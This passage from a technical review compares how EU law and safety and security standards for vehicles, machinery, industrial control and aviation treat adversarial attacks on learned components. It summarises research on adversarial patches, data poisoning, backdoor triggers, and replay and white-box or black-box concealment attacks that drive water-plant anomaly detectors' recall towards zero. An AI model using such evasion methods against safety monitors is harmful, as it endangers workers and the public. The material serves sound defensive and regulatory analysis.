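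*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) explains that machine learning research treats both adversarial and non-adversarial changes as questions of robustness, whereas the Act uses "robustness" for non-adversarial changes and puts adversarial ones under cybersecurity. A sign bleached by the sun thus falls under paragraph 4 and a sign with an adversarial patch under paragraph 5, much as ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 divide them. Unlike the two ISO standards, both paragraphs bind the same provider for the same system, so a safety team does not have to wait for findings from work done under a cybersecurity standard.

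The patch also fits paragraph 5 more easily than it fits the vehicle cybersecurity standard, because altering the system's outputs is enough. An analyst does not have to argue that an accurate picture of a patched sign has lost its integrity. The wording "unauthorised third parties" could be a problem in other cases, because a technician who holds up a patterned board to keep a robot running may be authorised to use the machine and is not obviously a third party.

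Article 15 contains no figure for robust accuracy. It requires providers to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, but does not extend this requirement to robustness or cybersecurity. It leaves measurement to future benchmarks and methods, which the Commission must encourage. Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in these provisions and offered their analysis to help those writing the benchmarks and standards.

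### How the Act treats vehicles, aircraft and machinery

Article 15 does not apply directly to road vehicles, aircraft or, since July 2026, machinery. Broadly, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates. An annex lists those product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. For products in Section B, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, leaves in force only a few articles on classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws. Article 15 is not among them.

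The braking camera would surely count as a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendments exclude systems that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would be dangerous, so a car maker could not avoid the classification by marketing automatic steering as a comfort feature. But because the car is a Section B product, the classification triggers few obligations under the Act.

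The requirements can still reach these sectors through their own laws, though the strength of the link varies. For aviation, the Commission must ensure that the Act's requirements are "taken into account" when it adopts rules on AI safety components. The 2026 amendments extended this duty to seven articles of the EU's aviation law. The original Act made similar changes to the laws on vehicle approval. This duty is fairly weak, because the Commission could consider adversarial robustness and decide that the existing rules on vehicle cybersecurity are enough. For now, a European car maker's main legal duty concerning the patched stop sign still comes from UN Regulation 155.

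The link is stronger for machinery. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must ensure that the relevant requirements of the AI Act are "reflected". They must apply by August 2, 2028 and give a consistent level of protection. A robot cell with a learned person detector should therefore eventually have to meet requirements close to those in Article 15 of the AI Act, although the wording may differ. Until standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

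The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties because the supporting standards were late. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, so Article 15 will apply directly to some industrial operators, and earlier than its equivalent applies to machine builders.

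For Section A products, the Commission can limit Article 15 where the product law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. The Act also exempts systems that were on the market before the duties apply, unless their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model.

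This second rule could discourage providers from hardening learned components. As attacks improve, the natural response is to retrain the model. If an authority treats retraining as a significant change of design, a provider takes on the full set of duties by hardening an old model but avoids them by leaving it alone. This effect is unintended, and a small update might well fall below the threshold.

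### The draft standard prEN 18282

Most providers will probably try to meet paragraph 5 by following a *harmonised standard*, a European standard that supports a particular law. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The standard for paragraph 5, *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, sent it out for comment on May 7, 2026, and DIN (2026) gave the German public until July 15 to respond.

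The target publication date is January 12, 2027, which may be optimistic. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines for the whole set of standards. Only one standard, on quality management, had been published by the time of that update.

The draft covers every kind of high-risk AI system, and DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a project listing, describes it as not specific to any sector. For each kind of attack, the draft has separate clauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, which are the five verbs the Act uses. For the braking camera, a provider might prevent some attacks by training on patched signs and detect others by comparing the camera with a map. The car could respond by slowing down, and the provider could later resolve the weakness by retraining.

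The draft defines "control" as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. Safety engineers do something similar when they add a second sensor or cap a robot's speed. Of the five headings, a functional safety measure would fit most naturally under this one.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example is too narrow because it requires a "small perturbation" of a typical or expected input. Faint pixel changes clearly qualify, but a bright patch may not. However, the draft also defines model evasion as any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, and its clause on measures covers both adversarial examples and model evasion.

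The draft goes beyond the Act in its treatment of testing. It has a clause on adversarial testing, with headings for choosing the relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating how much the attacker knows. A test result means little without a statement of the attacker's knowledge, because a model that resists black-box attacks may fail almost every time against white-box ones. A later heading is for acceptance criteria, and according to its scope, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal.

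The draft's acceptance criteria probably do not set a fixed threshold. They take up less than a page of a document that has to cover water utilities, medical devices and recruitment software, and a single figure for robust accuracy would probably not suit all of them. More likely, the provider sets its own criteria and has to defend them. The draft's principles support this reading. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, CEN-CENELEC would let the provider use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

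The draft, prEN 18282, also has no normative references, so it makes no other standard part of its requirements. ISO/SAE 21434, by contrast, takes its safety impact ratings from ISO 26262. A provider who follows the draft can treat harm to people as a consequence of an attack, because the introduction mentions such harm, but does not have to start from a safety integrity level.

### ETSI EN 304 223 and the Common Criteria

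*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, is already in force as a European standard. Unlike prEN 18282, it is not linked to an EU law, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

ETSI's main requirement on attacks is that developers and operators "shall" ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Covering attacks and ordinary faults in a single requirement fits poorly with the idea that protecting against one conflicts with protecting against the other. Read literally, this requirement is also the strongest in any of these documents, since no known defence makes a large vision model withstand every attack.

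The provisions that follow make it much weaker. ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks, but operators then choose controls based on several considerations, including cost and their own risk tolerance. This rule is reasonable for a chatbot that might leak company data, but it is poorly suited to functional safety, where the integrity level depends on how badly people could be hurt and a company's risk tolerance should not lower it.

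If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operator, who must tell the end users. The car's owner might learn about the patch attack from a notice, but the pedestrian at the junction would not. Developers must also test every released system as part of a security assessment, and should use independent testers, but the standard does not specify which attacks to try or what result is good enough.

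ISO/IEC has also begun work on a more formal kind of evaluation. Project 26160 adapts the Common Criteria, under which an independent laboratory checks a product against stated security claims. TR 5469 cites part of this scheme, ISO/IEC 18045, only for attacks that break software. The new project would add notes on applying the scheme's assurance requirements to AI and a class of AI-specific security functions. It is at an early stage, with a working draft.

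This approach could eventually suit learned components better than a fixed accuracy figure. Common Criteria evaluators already rate how hard an attack is to carry out, much as vehicle security engineers rate attack feasibility. A supplier could claim that its detector resists attackers up to a certain rating, and a laboratory could try to disprove the claim. Nobody has yet settled how to rate an attack that uses a printed patch.

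### Thresholds and justified processes

None of these documents sets a minimum robust accuracy. They differ in how much they ask a developer to test and justify.

| Document | Standing | What it asks about adversarial inputs | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Evaluate the effect on safety, then decide on countermeasures | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation | General considerations on security threats | None announced |
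| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not directly for vehicles, aircraft or machinery | Resilience, with measures that suit the risk | None; providers declare accuracy only |
| prEN 18282 | Draft standard | Adversarial tests with acceptance criteria | Probably one that the provider sets |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Withstand attacks; test before release | None |
| ISO/IEC 26160 | Early draft | Independent evaluation of security functions | Not settled |

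There are good reasons not to set a numerical robustness threshold in a cross-sector standard. Robust accuracy under small pixel changes gives little information about robustness to adversarial stickers, and a model that scores well against last year's attacks may score much lower against this year's. A threshold strict enough for a robot next to a worker would also make no sense for software that sorts job applications.

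But a purely process-based rule is of little use to the safety engineer. Two suppliers could follow the same standard and document their work well, even if one accepts a robust accuracy of 30% and the other requires 80%. A machine builder who buys the detector needs to know which figure applies, and under what attack.

A cross-sector standard could instead fix how robustness is measured and leave sector standards to set how much each safety function needs. It would specify which attacks to run, what the attacker knows and how much effort the tester must make, so that results from different suppliers are comparable. The headings in prEN 18282 suggest something like this, and Article 15 provides for the Commission to encourage it. For machinery, the required level would have to come from standards that mostly predate learned components and whose security counterparts concentrate on networks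 and access.

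## Industrial automation under IEC 62443 and IEC TR 63069

A factory might use an unfenced robot arm to stack boxes. A camera above the arm sends images to a neural network trained to detect people, and a safety controller stops the arm when the network detects someone nearby. If the network misses a person, the arm keeps moving. The company that builds this cell would use IEC 61508, or a machinery standard derived from it, for the stop function, and IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, for security. IEC TR 63069 gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together.

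### Zones, conduits and security levels

Different parts of IEC 62443 apply to different companies. IEC explains in an overview of the series that Part 2-1 covers the security programme of the asset owner, the company that runs the plant, while Part 2-4 covers the firms that install and maintain its systems. Part 4-1 sets requirements for how suppliers develop products, and Part 4-2 sets technical requirements for the products themselves. The series changes one part at a time. SEQRED's *IEC 62443*, a security company's guide, lists a 2024 revision of Part 2-1 and a December 2025 specification, Part 1-6, on the industrial internet of things.

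For the robot cell, engineers start with Part 3-2. They divide the plant into *zones*, which are groups of assets with similar risk, and *conduits*, which are the communications between zones. The camera, the safety controller and the computer that runs the model could form one zone, and the server that trains the model could form another. The conduit between them would carry each new version of the model. The engineers then assess the risk in each zone and conduit and set a target *security level* from 1 to 4.

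The levels describe the attacker that the countermeasures should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills, and level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means and specific knowledge of control systems. At level 4, the attacker also has large resources and strong motivation. Lecture notes from LMU (2026) show a sample plant with level 2 for the office network, level 3 for the control system and level 4 for the safety system.

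A single number is a simplification. Strictly, a zone's level is a list of seven numbers, one for each *foundational requirement*:

| Foundational requirement | What it could mean for the robot cell |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Only known users and devices can connect to the controller |
| Use control | An operator can restart the robot but cannot replace the network |
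| System integrity | Nobody can alter the weights or the image stream unnoticed |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot copy the weights or the images |
| Restricted data flow | Office computers cannot reach the camera |
| Timely response to events | Staff learn of a break-in soon enough to act |
| Resource availability | A flood of network traffic does not hold up the images |

Part 3-3 lists the technical requirements a system must meet under each heading to reach a given level. If old equipment cannot meet one of them, the owner may use a *compensating countermeasure* that provides the same protection in another way.

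In IEC's example list, (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), the fourth number is low because confidentiality is not a security objective in that zone. This is a natural choice for a conventional machine, where leaked data such as a conveyor's speed would rarely cause injury. But anyone who copies a person detector's weights can mount a white-box attack on it, so a low confidentiality number for a learned component can also weaken safety.

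### The security environment in IEC TR 63069

IEC TR 63069, whose full title is *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC, 2019), reflects its committee's concern that security incidents could disable safety functions as plants became more connected. It is a technical report and therefore guidance. The first edition is still the one IEC (2019) sells, and Europe uses the same text, which CENELEC published as *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020).

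IEC TR 63069 keeps safety and security separate. It defines a *safety domain*, which covers activities under IEC 61508, and a *security domain*, which covers activities under IEC 62443. The safety and security teams each do their own risk assessments, which feed into a higher-level assessment. The report also recommends activities for each stage of the life cycle so that the teams work together.

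IEC connects safety and security through the *security environment*, which it defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". This suggests a division of labour in which the security team builds and maintains the environment, and the safety team analyses the stop function inside it, largely as if attackers did not exist. Safety engineers can then keep using failure rates and diagnostic coverage.

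This is a reasonable approximation for a conventional safety controller, provided that someone periodically checks that the countermeasures still work. It is much less reasonable for the person detector, because no known countermeasure is fully effective against printed adversarial patterns. The cell may therefore never be inside a security environment as IEC defines it, and a safety engineer who assumes that it is leaves these attacks out of the analysis.

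A second sensor would fit IEC's definition of a countermeasure, which includes any device or technique that minimises the harm an attack can cause. But a second sensor that detects people is safety equipment, and the safety team would have to specify it. The environment that was supposed to protect the safety system would then depend on that system.

The report causes a similar problem by defining an attack as a deliberate attempt to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. Someone who walks past the camera in a patterned jacket evades no password or firewall, and violates the policy only if the policy covers clothing. The report adds that an active attack may try to "affect" how system resources operate, which better describes wearing the jacket.

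As with road vehicles, motive affects whether an act counts as a safety or a security matter. The report has one subclause on reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it labels as safety, and another on preventing malevolent and unauthorised actions, which it labels as security. A worker who wears the jacket to keep the robot running through a shift would probably fall under the first and a saboteur under the second, although the robot is equally dangerous in both cases.

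IEC TR 63069 has less than a page on trade-off analysis and less than a page on its guiding principles, so the teams will have to settle most of the details themselves when safety and security measures conflict. In the robot cell, for example, the security team may want to install a hardened model within days of learning about a new attack, while the safety team wants weeks to revalidate it. During a break-in, the security team may also want to cut the cell off from the plant network. That is dangerous if the stop signal travels over the same cable, unless the arm stops when it loses contact with the network.

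### Which attacks a protected zone stops

Even if the owner has done all of this well and the cell's zone meets its target level, the zone protects the detector well against some attacks and hardly at all against others.

| Attack | Effect of the zone |
|---|---|
| Replacing or editing the model file | **Blocks it**, through use control and integrity checks |
| Altering images on the way from the camera to the computer | **Blocks it**, if the camera authenticates its data |
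| Breaking into the training server | **Blocks it** only if the server is in a protected zone too |
| Copying the weights to prepare a white-box attack | **Blocks it**, if the owner set a high level for confidentiality |
| Wearing a printed pattern in view of the camera | **Does not block it** |
| Causing a false reading in a genuine sensor, for example by shining a bright light into the lens | **Does not block it** |

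The first four attacks require access to files or data, which IEC 62443 protects. The training server may get too little attention. If the owner trains the network on an office server at level 2 and installs it in a safety zone at level 4, the safety zone's behaviour depends on data with level 2 protection. A signature on the model file would show that the file came from the right server, but not that the training data were clean. If a supplier trains the model, the owner's zones do not protect the training.

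In the last two attacks, every message is authentic, as with the patched coat in front of the car's camera. PLCnext's *Foundational Requirements (FR) and System Requirements (SR)*, a help page from an automation supplier, describes system integrity as preventing unauthorised people and systems from modifying information, but the person in the jacket has not modified any information. Locks and badges can keep strangers away from the cell, but the employees who work there are the people most likely to stand in front of the camera.

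Like the cybersecurity assurance levels for vehicles, a security level therefore provides almost no information about a model's robustness. An assessor can use it to judge how hard it would be to steal or replace the model. This helps the assessor decide whether to test mainly with white-box or black-box attacks, but the test is still necessary.

The attacker scale is also a poor fit. It rates attackers by their knowledge of control systems, but designing a pattern takes knowledge of machine learning, and wearing one takes neither. If someone publishes a working design, an attacker with level 1 or level 2 abilities could defeat a detector in a level 4 zone. The owner would not have to add compensating countermeasures, because IEC 62443 has no requirement on model robustness to compensate for.

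A better approach is to limit what the robot can do when the model is wrong. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a project for Hitachi in which a simulated robot arm moved a workpiece while a worker entered the shared space in various ways. The institute surrounded the learned motion planner with an "envelope" of protective and monitoring measures, based on the architecture in ISO/IEC TR 5469, and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and the full set raised it further. However, the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely on its own.

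The project covered the general risks of AI and did not mention attacks. An envelope would protect someone in a patterned jacket only if it had another source of information, such as a laser scanner or a pressure mat. The supervision function for the patched stop sign has the same limitation.

### Attacks on learned anomaly detectors

The best experimental evidence from industrial control concerns a different learned component, the *anomaly detector*, which learns how a plant's sensor readings normally behave and raises an alarm when they deviate. Owners can use one to meet the requirement for a timely response to events, which makes it part of the security environment. If an attacker can fool it, a countermeasure that the safety team relies on may be ineffective.

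Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector for water systems. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. Because the network has seen only normal operation, it reproduces normal readings well and unusual ones badly. For *n* sensors with readings r₁ to rₙ and reproduced values v₁ to vₙ, the error at each moment is

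ε = (1/n) × [(r₁ − v₁)² + … + (rₙ − vₙ)²].

The detector raises an alarm when the average of ε over a short window exceeds a threshold, chosen so that 99.5% of the errors on the training data fall below it.

The attacker in these experiments is already damaging the process, for instance by switching pumps, and alters the sensor readings sent to the detector to hide the damage. The researchers compared three methods. In a *replay* attack, the attacker sends readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. A white-box attacker knows the detector, finds the reading that contributes most to the error, changes it to another value from its normal range, and repeats this until the error falls below the threshold. A black-box attacker does not know the detector's parameters, but eavesdrops on normal operation and trains a second autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

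The researchers used data from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables, and from 82 sensors in WADI, a real testbed in Singapore. They measured *recall*, the share of the time under attack that the detector flags.

| Attacker's method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay, all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| White-box, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Black-box, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.31 |
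| Replay, sensors of one controller | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box, sensors of one controller | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box, sensors of one controller | 0.34 | 0.36 |

An attacker who controls every reading does not need machine learning, because replaying old recordings works as well or better. Replay is less reliable when the attacker controls fewer sensors, since the recorded values no longer match the genuine ones around them. According to the paper's summary, replay raises more alarms than it prevents when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors. That seems too general, because replay still cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36 in the one-controller tests on BATADAL.

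The team also ran the attacks live on the WADI testbed. The detector flagged four of five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when they were concealed with either the white-box or the black-box method. The black-box method took about five milliseconds per set of readings, far less than the ten seconds between samples.

These results partly support the zone model. All three methods require the attacker to change data on its way to the detector. Erba and colleagues acknowledge that fully authenticated sensor signals would prevent this, though they would somewhat impair normal operation. But many plants have equipment too old to support authentication. An attacker who has taken over a controller could also send false readings with valid credentials, and the one-controller rows show how much damage that can do.

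The table also gives a rough idea of how much it helps to keep the detector's design secret. Secrecy helped noticeably on WADI when the attacker controlled all the sensors, with recall of 0.31 against a black-box attacker and 0.07 against a white-box one. It made no difference on BATADAL. Keeping process data secret may not help much, because about 16 hours of normal data from WADI were enough for the black-box attacker to reduce recall to 0.24.

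Detectors without deep learning are not necessarily safer. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four such detectors from leading security conferences against crude false signals, including a sensor value that stays constant. Three were vulnerable, and in some cases recall fell to zero. A human operator could have spotted these signals because they obviously violate the physics of the plant. The detectors had learned some statistical regularities in the data but not the physical relations behind them.

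An obvious response is to train detectors on adversarial samples. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, did this for SWaT, a water treatment testbed also in Singapore. They generated 112,480 adversarial samples from recorded attacks, added them to 410,400 normal records and trained classifiers based on decision trees. The classifiers reached 95% accuracy on the attack recordings.

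The 95% figure is weaker than it looks. About 88% of the test records are normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would score 88%. The adversarial samples came from the same recordings that later served as the test set, although the original attack records were not in the training data. The 95% also refers to ordinary attacks, so it does not show how the hardened classifiers would perform against an adaptive attacker.

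Attackers can also interfere earlier, through the records from which a detector learns what is normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on SWaT data after mixing attack records into the supposedly normal training set. They measured the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Adding attack records equal to just 1% of the training set had these effects on four of the most accurate detectors:

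| Detector | F1, clean training data | F1, after adding 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.34 |

Simpler methods degraded much less. A detector based on principal component analysis started at 0.81 and lost at most 0.05, even when the added records amounted to 10%. An isolation forest, which scores a reading by how easily random splits of the data isolate it, did not degrade at all. However, it missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data, so its stability alone is of little use.

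Ozbek and colleagues point out that attack records can enter the training set through missing labels or careless merging of files, so this kind of damage does not require a skilled attacker. They tested only one plant, and they kept the data for setting the alarm threshold clean, which may be optimistic. An owner who chooses a detector by its accuracy on clean data could easily pick one of those most sensitive to such contamination. The archive of past sensor readings arguably needs the same protection as the detector.

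### Guidance for operators of critical infrastructure

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. The document is voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure owners and operators on using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes. It treats functional safety and security together more directly than IEC 62443 does. The risks it lists include manipulating AI data, models and software to bypass functional safety measures.

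The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because such models can fabricate plausible but false information. They are less definite about other kinds of machine learning. They note that some modern controllers already run small pretrained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state, and they do not advise against it. They therefore give no clear advice on whether the robot cell's person detector is acceptable.

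Several of the recommendations would limit the harm from the attacks described above. CISA and its partners want owners to have a failsafe that returns any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. They suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, including vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses. These checks would probably expose the crude signals that fooled three of Erba and Tippenhauer's four detectors. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, without giving it permanent access to the plant's network.

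That last design has a drawback, which the agencies partly recognise. Collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan a more targeted attack, and the WADI results suggest that less than a day's worth of data may be enough to train a concealment tool.

The advice to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop suits a water plant, where tanks fill over hours, but it helps little with a robot arm that has to stop in a fraction of a second. For the arm, the equivalent of a human in the loop is a conventional protective device that does not depend on the network.

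### Protection against corruption in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 makes some protection against attackers a safety requirement for machines sold in the European Union. Its essential health and safety requirements include a clause headed "Protection against corruption", under which manufacturers must adequately protect software and data critical for a machine's compliance against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software.

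A person detector's weights are surely critical software or data in this sense, so the manufacturer would have to protect them. The printed pattern leaves the weights and software unchanged, so a separate clause on control systems fits it better. Where the risks call for it, that clause requires control systems to withstand external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. Aiming a pattern at the camera appears to count as such an attempt once such patterns are publicly known. As in the AI Act, the words "third parties" leave some doubt about whether employees are covered.

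Standards in this area focus on corruption. CENELEC started work on EN 50742, a dedicated standard to support the corruption clause. Internationally, IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023), covers security threats to safety-related control systems and includes a clause on protection against corruption. It replaced a 2019 technical report, which StandICT.eu summarises as guidance on applying IEC 62443 to threats that could stop a machine from operating safely.

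The countermeasures in IEC TS 63074 are grouped under the same seven headings as the foundational requirements of IEC 62443, from identification and authentication to resource availability, so they probably have the same limits as the protected zone. A manufacturer who fully protects the neural network's files but never tests the network against printed patterns could satisfy the corruption clause and still fail the clause on control systems.

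## Aviation security standards and machine learning

Aviation certification already treats cybersecurity as a safety matter. *Airworthiness security* covers only attacks that could endanger an aircraft. The original DO-356, a methods document, excludes the security of business interests, according to the scope reproduced in the GlobalSpec standards catalogue. Aviation engineers therefore assess one kind of damage instead of the four that car makers rate.

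The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a landing aid for small aeroplanes, made by Daedalean, as an example in its guidance on machine learning. A forward-facing camera films the ground, and a neural network finds the runway in each image. Other software tracks the runway from image to image and works out how far the aeroplane is from the correct approach path, sideways and vertically. The pilot gets guidance similar to that of a radio-based landing system, with a flag that shows whether the guidance is valid. The system is meant for daylight and good visibility, and the camera is its only external sensor.

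### The airworthiness security process

EUROCAE in Europe and RTCA in the United States publish matching versions of the main standards, so each has two numbers. ED-202/DO-326 sets out the security process for developing and certifying an aircraft, ED-203/DO-356 gives methods for that process, and ED-204/DO-355 covers aircraft in service. They address *intentional unauthorised electronic interaction*, which is roughly deliberate electronic tampering with an aircraft's systems or data. *ED-202B* (2024) supplements the existing certification guidance with data requirements and compliance objectives for this threat.

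EASA describes three core steps. The developer assesses the product's security risks, adds mitigations until the remaining risk is acceptable, and verifies that the mitigations work. Verification should combine analysis, reviews and "security-oriented robustness testing".

The security process and the safety assessment need results from each other. A safety assessment starts from *failure conditions*, which Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes as aircraft-level conditions that can affect the aircraft or the people in it. A *threat condition* is the security equivalent, caused by an attacker. False guidance that leads the aeroplane to the ground short of the runway can be both. The safety team can tell the security team how severe this would be, since the severity does not depend on the cause. In return, the security team can identify which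 failures an attacker could produce at will, including combinations that the safety team had dismissed as too unlikely.

The legal basis is in the certification rules. In 2020 EASA amended its specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft to cover safety risks from security threats. The provision for large aeroplanes is CS 25.1319. EASA's AMC 20-42 describes an acceptable way to comply, though not the only one. EASA applies this guidance to airborne systems that contain machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed an equivalent rule in August 2024.

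An authority may recognise an older edition of a standard even after a newer one is published. EUROCAE published ED-202B on October 17, 2024, according to Goebel (2024) in *New Publication*. But AMC 20-42 recognises the older ED-202A, together with ED-203A and ED-204A, according to Papageorgiou (July 2026) in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*. The new ER-042 answers common industry questions about applying ED-202B and ED-203A. EUROCAE's working group page, *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security*, lists a change to ED-203A as a draft with a target date of September 2025.

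| Document | What it covers | Edition or date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-202 / DO-326 | Security during development and certification | B (2024); AMC 20-42 recognises A | Industry standard |
| ED-203 / DO-356 | Methods for that process | A; EUROCAE lists a change as a draft | Industry standard |
| ED-204 / DO-355 | Security of aircraft in service | A | Industry standard |
| AMC 20-42 | How to comply with the certification rules | Came with the 2020 amendments | Accepted means, not the only one |
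| Part-IS | Security of aviation organisations | Applies since October 2025 and February 2026 | Law |

ED-204A applies from the start of operation to decommissioning. This matters for a learned component because someone may publish a new attack on it years after certification. According to the extract on GlobalSpec, an organisation that subcontracts any of the work ED-204A covers remains responsible for the aircraft's information security.

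Part-IS, the last row of the table, applies to organisations rather than aircraft. According to EASA's FAQ announcement, its two EU regulations became applicable on different dates. The first, on October 16, 2025, covers aerodromes and organisations that design and produce aircraft. The second, on February 22, 2026, covers airlines, maintenance firms and air traffic services, among others.

For the runway network, Part-IS may matter most before the aircraft exists. An intruder could poison the training images on a developer's servers, and an assessment of the finished product might not cover those servers. Part-IS requires an approved design organisation to manage the security of its own processes. The owner of the robot cell had no such assurance about a supplier that trains the model. However, a firm that only labels images may not need aviation approval, in which case the rules would apply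 to it mainly through its contract with the developer.

### EASA's security objectives for machine learning

EASA's guidance on learned components is a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. The paper is not binding, but EASA uses it as the basis for early approvals. It has three objectives on information security for the *applicant*, the company that seeks approval:

- IS-01: identify the security risks that affect safety, for each AI-based system and its data sets, including threats specific to machine learning.
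- IS-02: document how to mitigate the AI-specific risks.
- IS-03: validate and verify that the controls reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

These security objectives go well beyond ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI safety, whose scope does not mention attacks. They appear in the same document as the objectives for data quality and generalisation, so the engineers who train the runway network do not have to wait for another team to pass them on.

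For IS-01, EASA suggests that applicants consider evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks. In an oracle attack, an attacker submits carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs. EASA warns applicants not to treat oracle attacks only as a loss of intellectual property, because the attacker can use the results to design a more harmful attack.

EASA describes evasion as small changes in the input that cause large changes in the output. This description, like the definition in prEN 18282, may not cover evasion that uses a large, conspicuous pattern.

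To check for poisoning, EASA suggests testing the model with STRIP before it enters service. STRIP overlays an input with other images and measures how much the network's output varies. If the output hardly changes, the input may contain a backdoor trigger, since a trigger tends to override the rest of the image. But the test reveals a backdoor only if the tester has an input containing the trigger, which is unlikely before an attack, so a clean STRIP result at that stage is weak evidence for IS-03.

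EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a learned component may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. Designers should therefore aim for systems that are "resilient and capable of failing safely and securely" when they meet a new kind of attack.

EASA also allows extra risk mitigation to make up for some gaps in the evidence, such as when developers can only partly explain how the model works. It does not allow this for the security objectives. An applicant could still use a monitor or a second sensor as a security control, but would have to verify that it works against the attacks identified under IS-01.

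The strongest protection at present is probably a limit on where developers may use machine learning. Aviation grades the rigour of development in *development assurance levels* (DALs), from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E. EASA will initially accept only learned components that contain no items at level A or B. This limits the harm that any attack could do, even an unforeseen one. EASA instead attributes the limit to a lack of operating experience and of accepted methods for the most critical functions, and plans to revisit it.

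### Drafts that leave security for later

The aviation industry is writing its own standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers models up to level C that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes information security.

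ED-324 specifies how to train and test a neural network, but engineers who follow it can set requirements for data, training and performance without considering an attacker. There is a case for leaving security out of ED-324, since aviation has separate security standards and the first ballot on the draft had already produced about 1,800 comments. However, the general airworthiness security standards do not specify how to train or test a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800 has much the same gap, but in aviation EASA's concept paper covers part of it.

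The presentation also shows how difficult it would be to account for attacks later. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors, but these thresholds do not cover inputs that an attacker has searched for.

ED-324 was due to be published in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The group approved a subgroup on information security in July 2025, and its separate report on security concerns has the same target date. That report will assess concerns rather than set requirements, so any requirement on adversarial robustness would have to come in a later document.

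EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA presents the specifications as a response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15, which applies to aircraft only through aviation law. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual parts of aviation.

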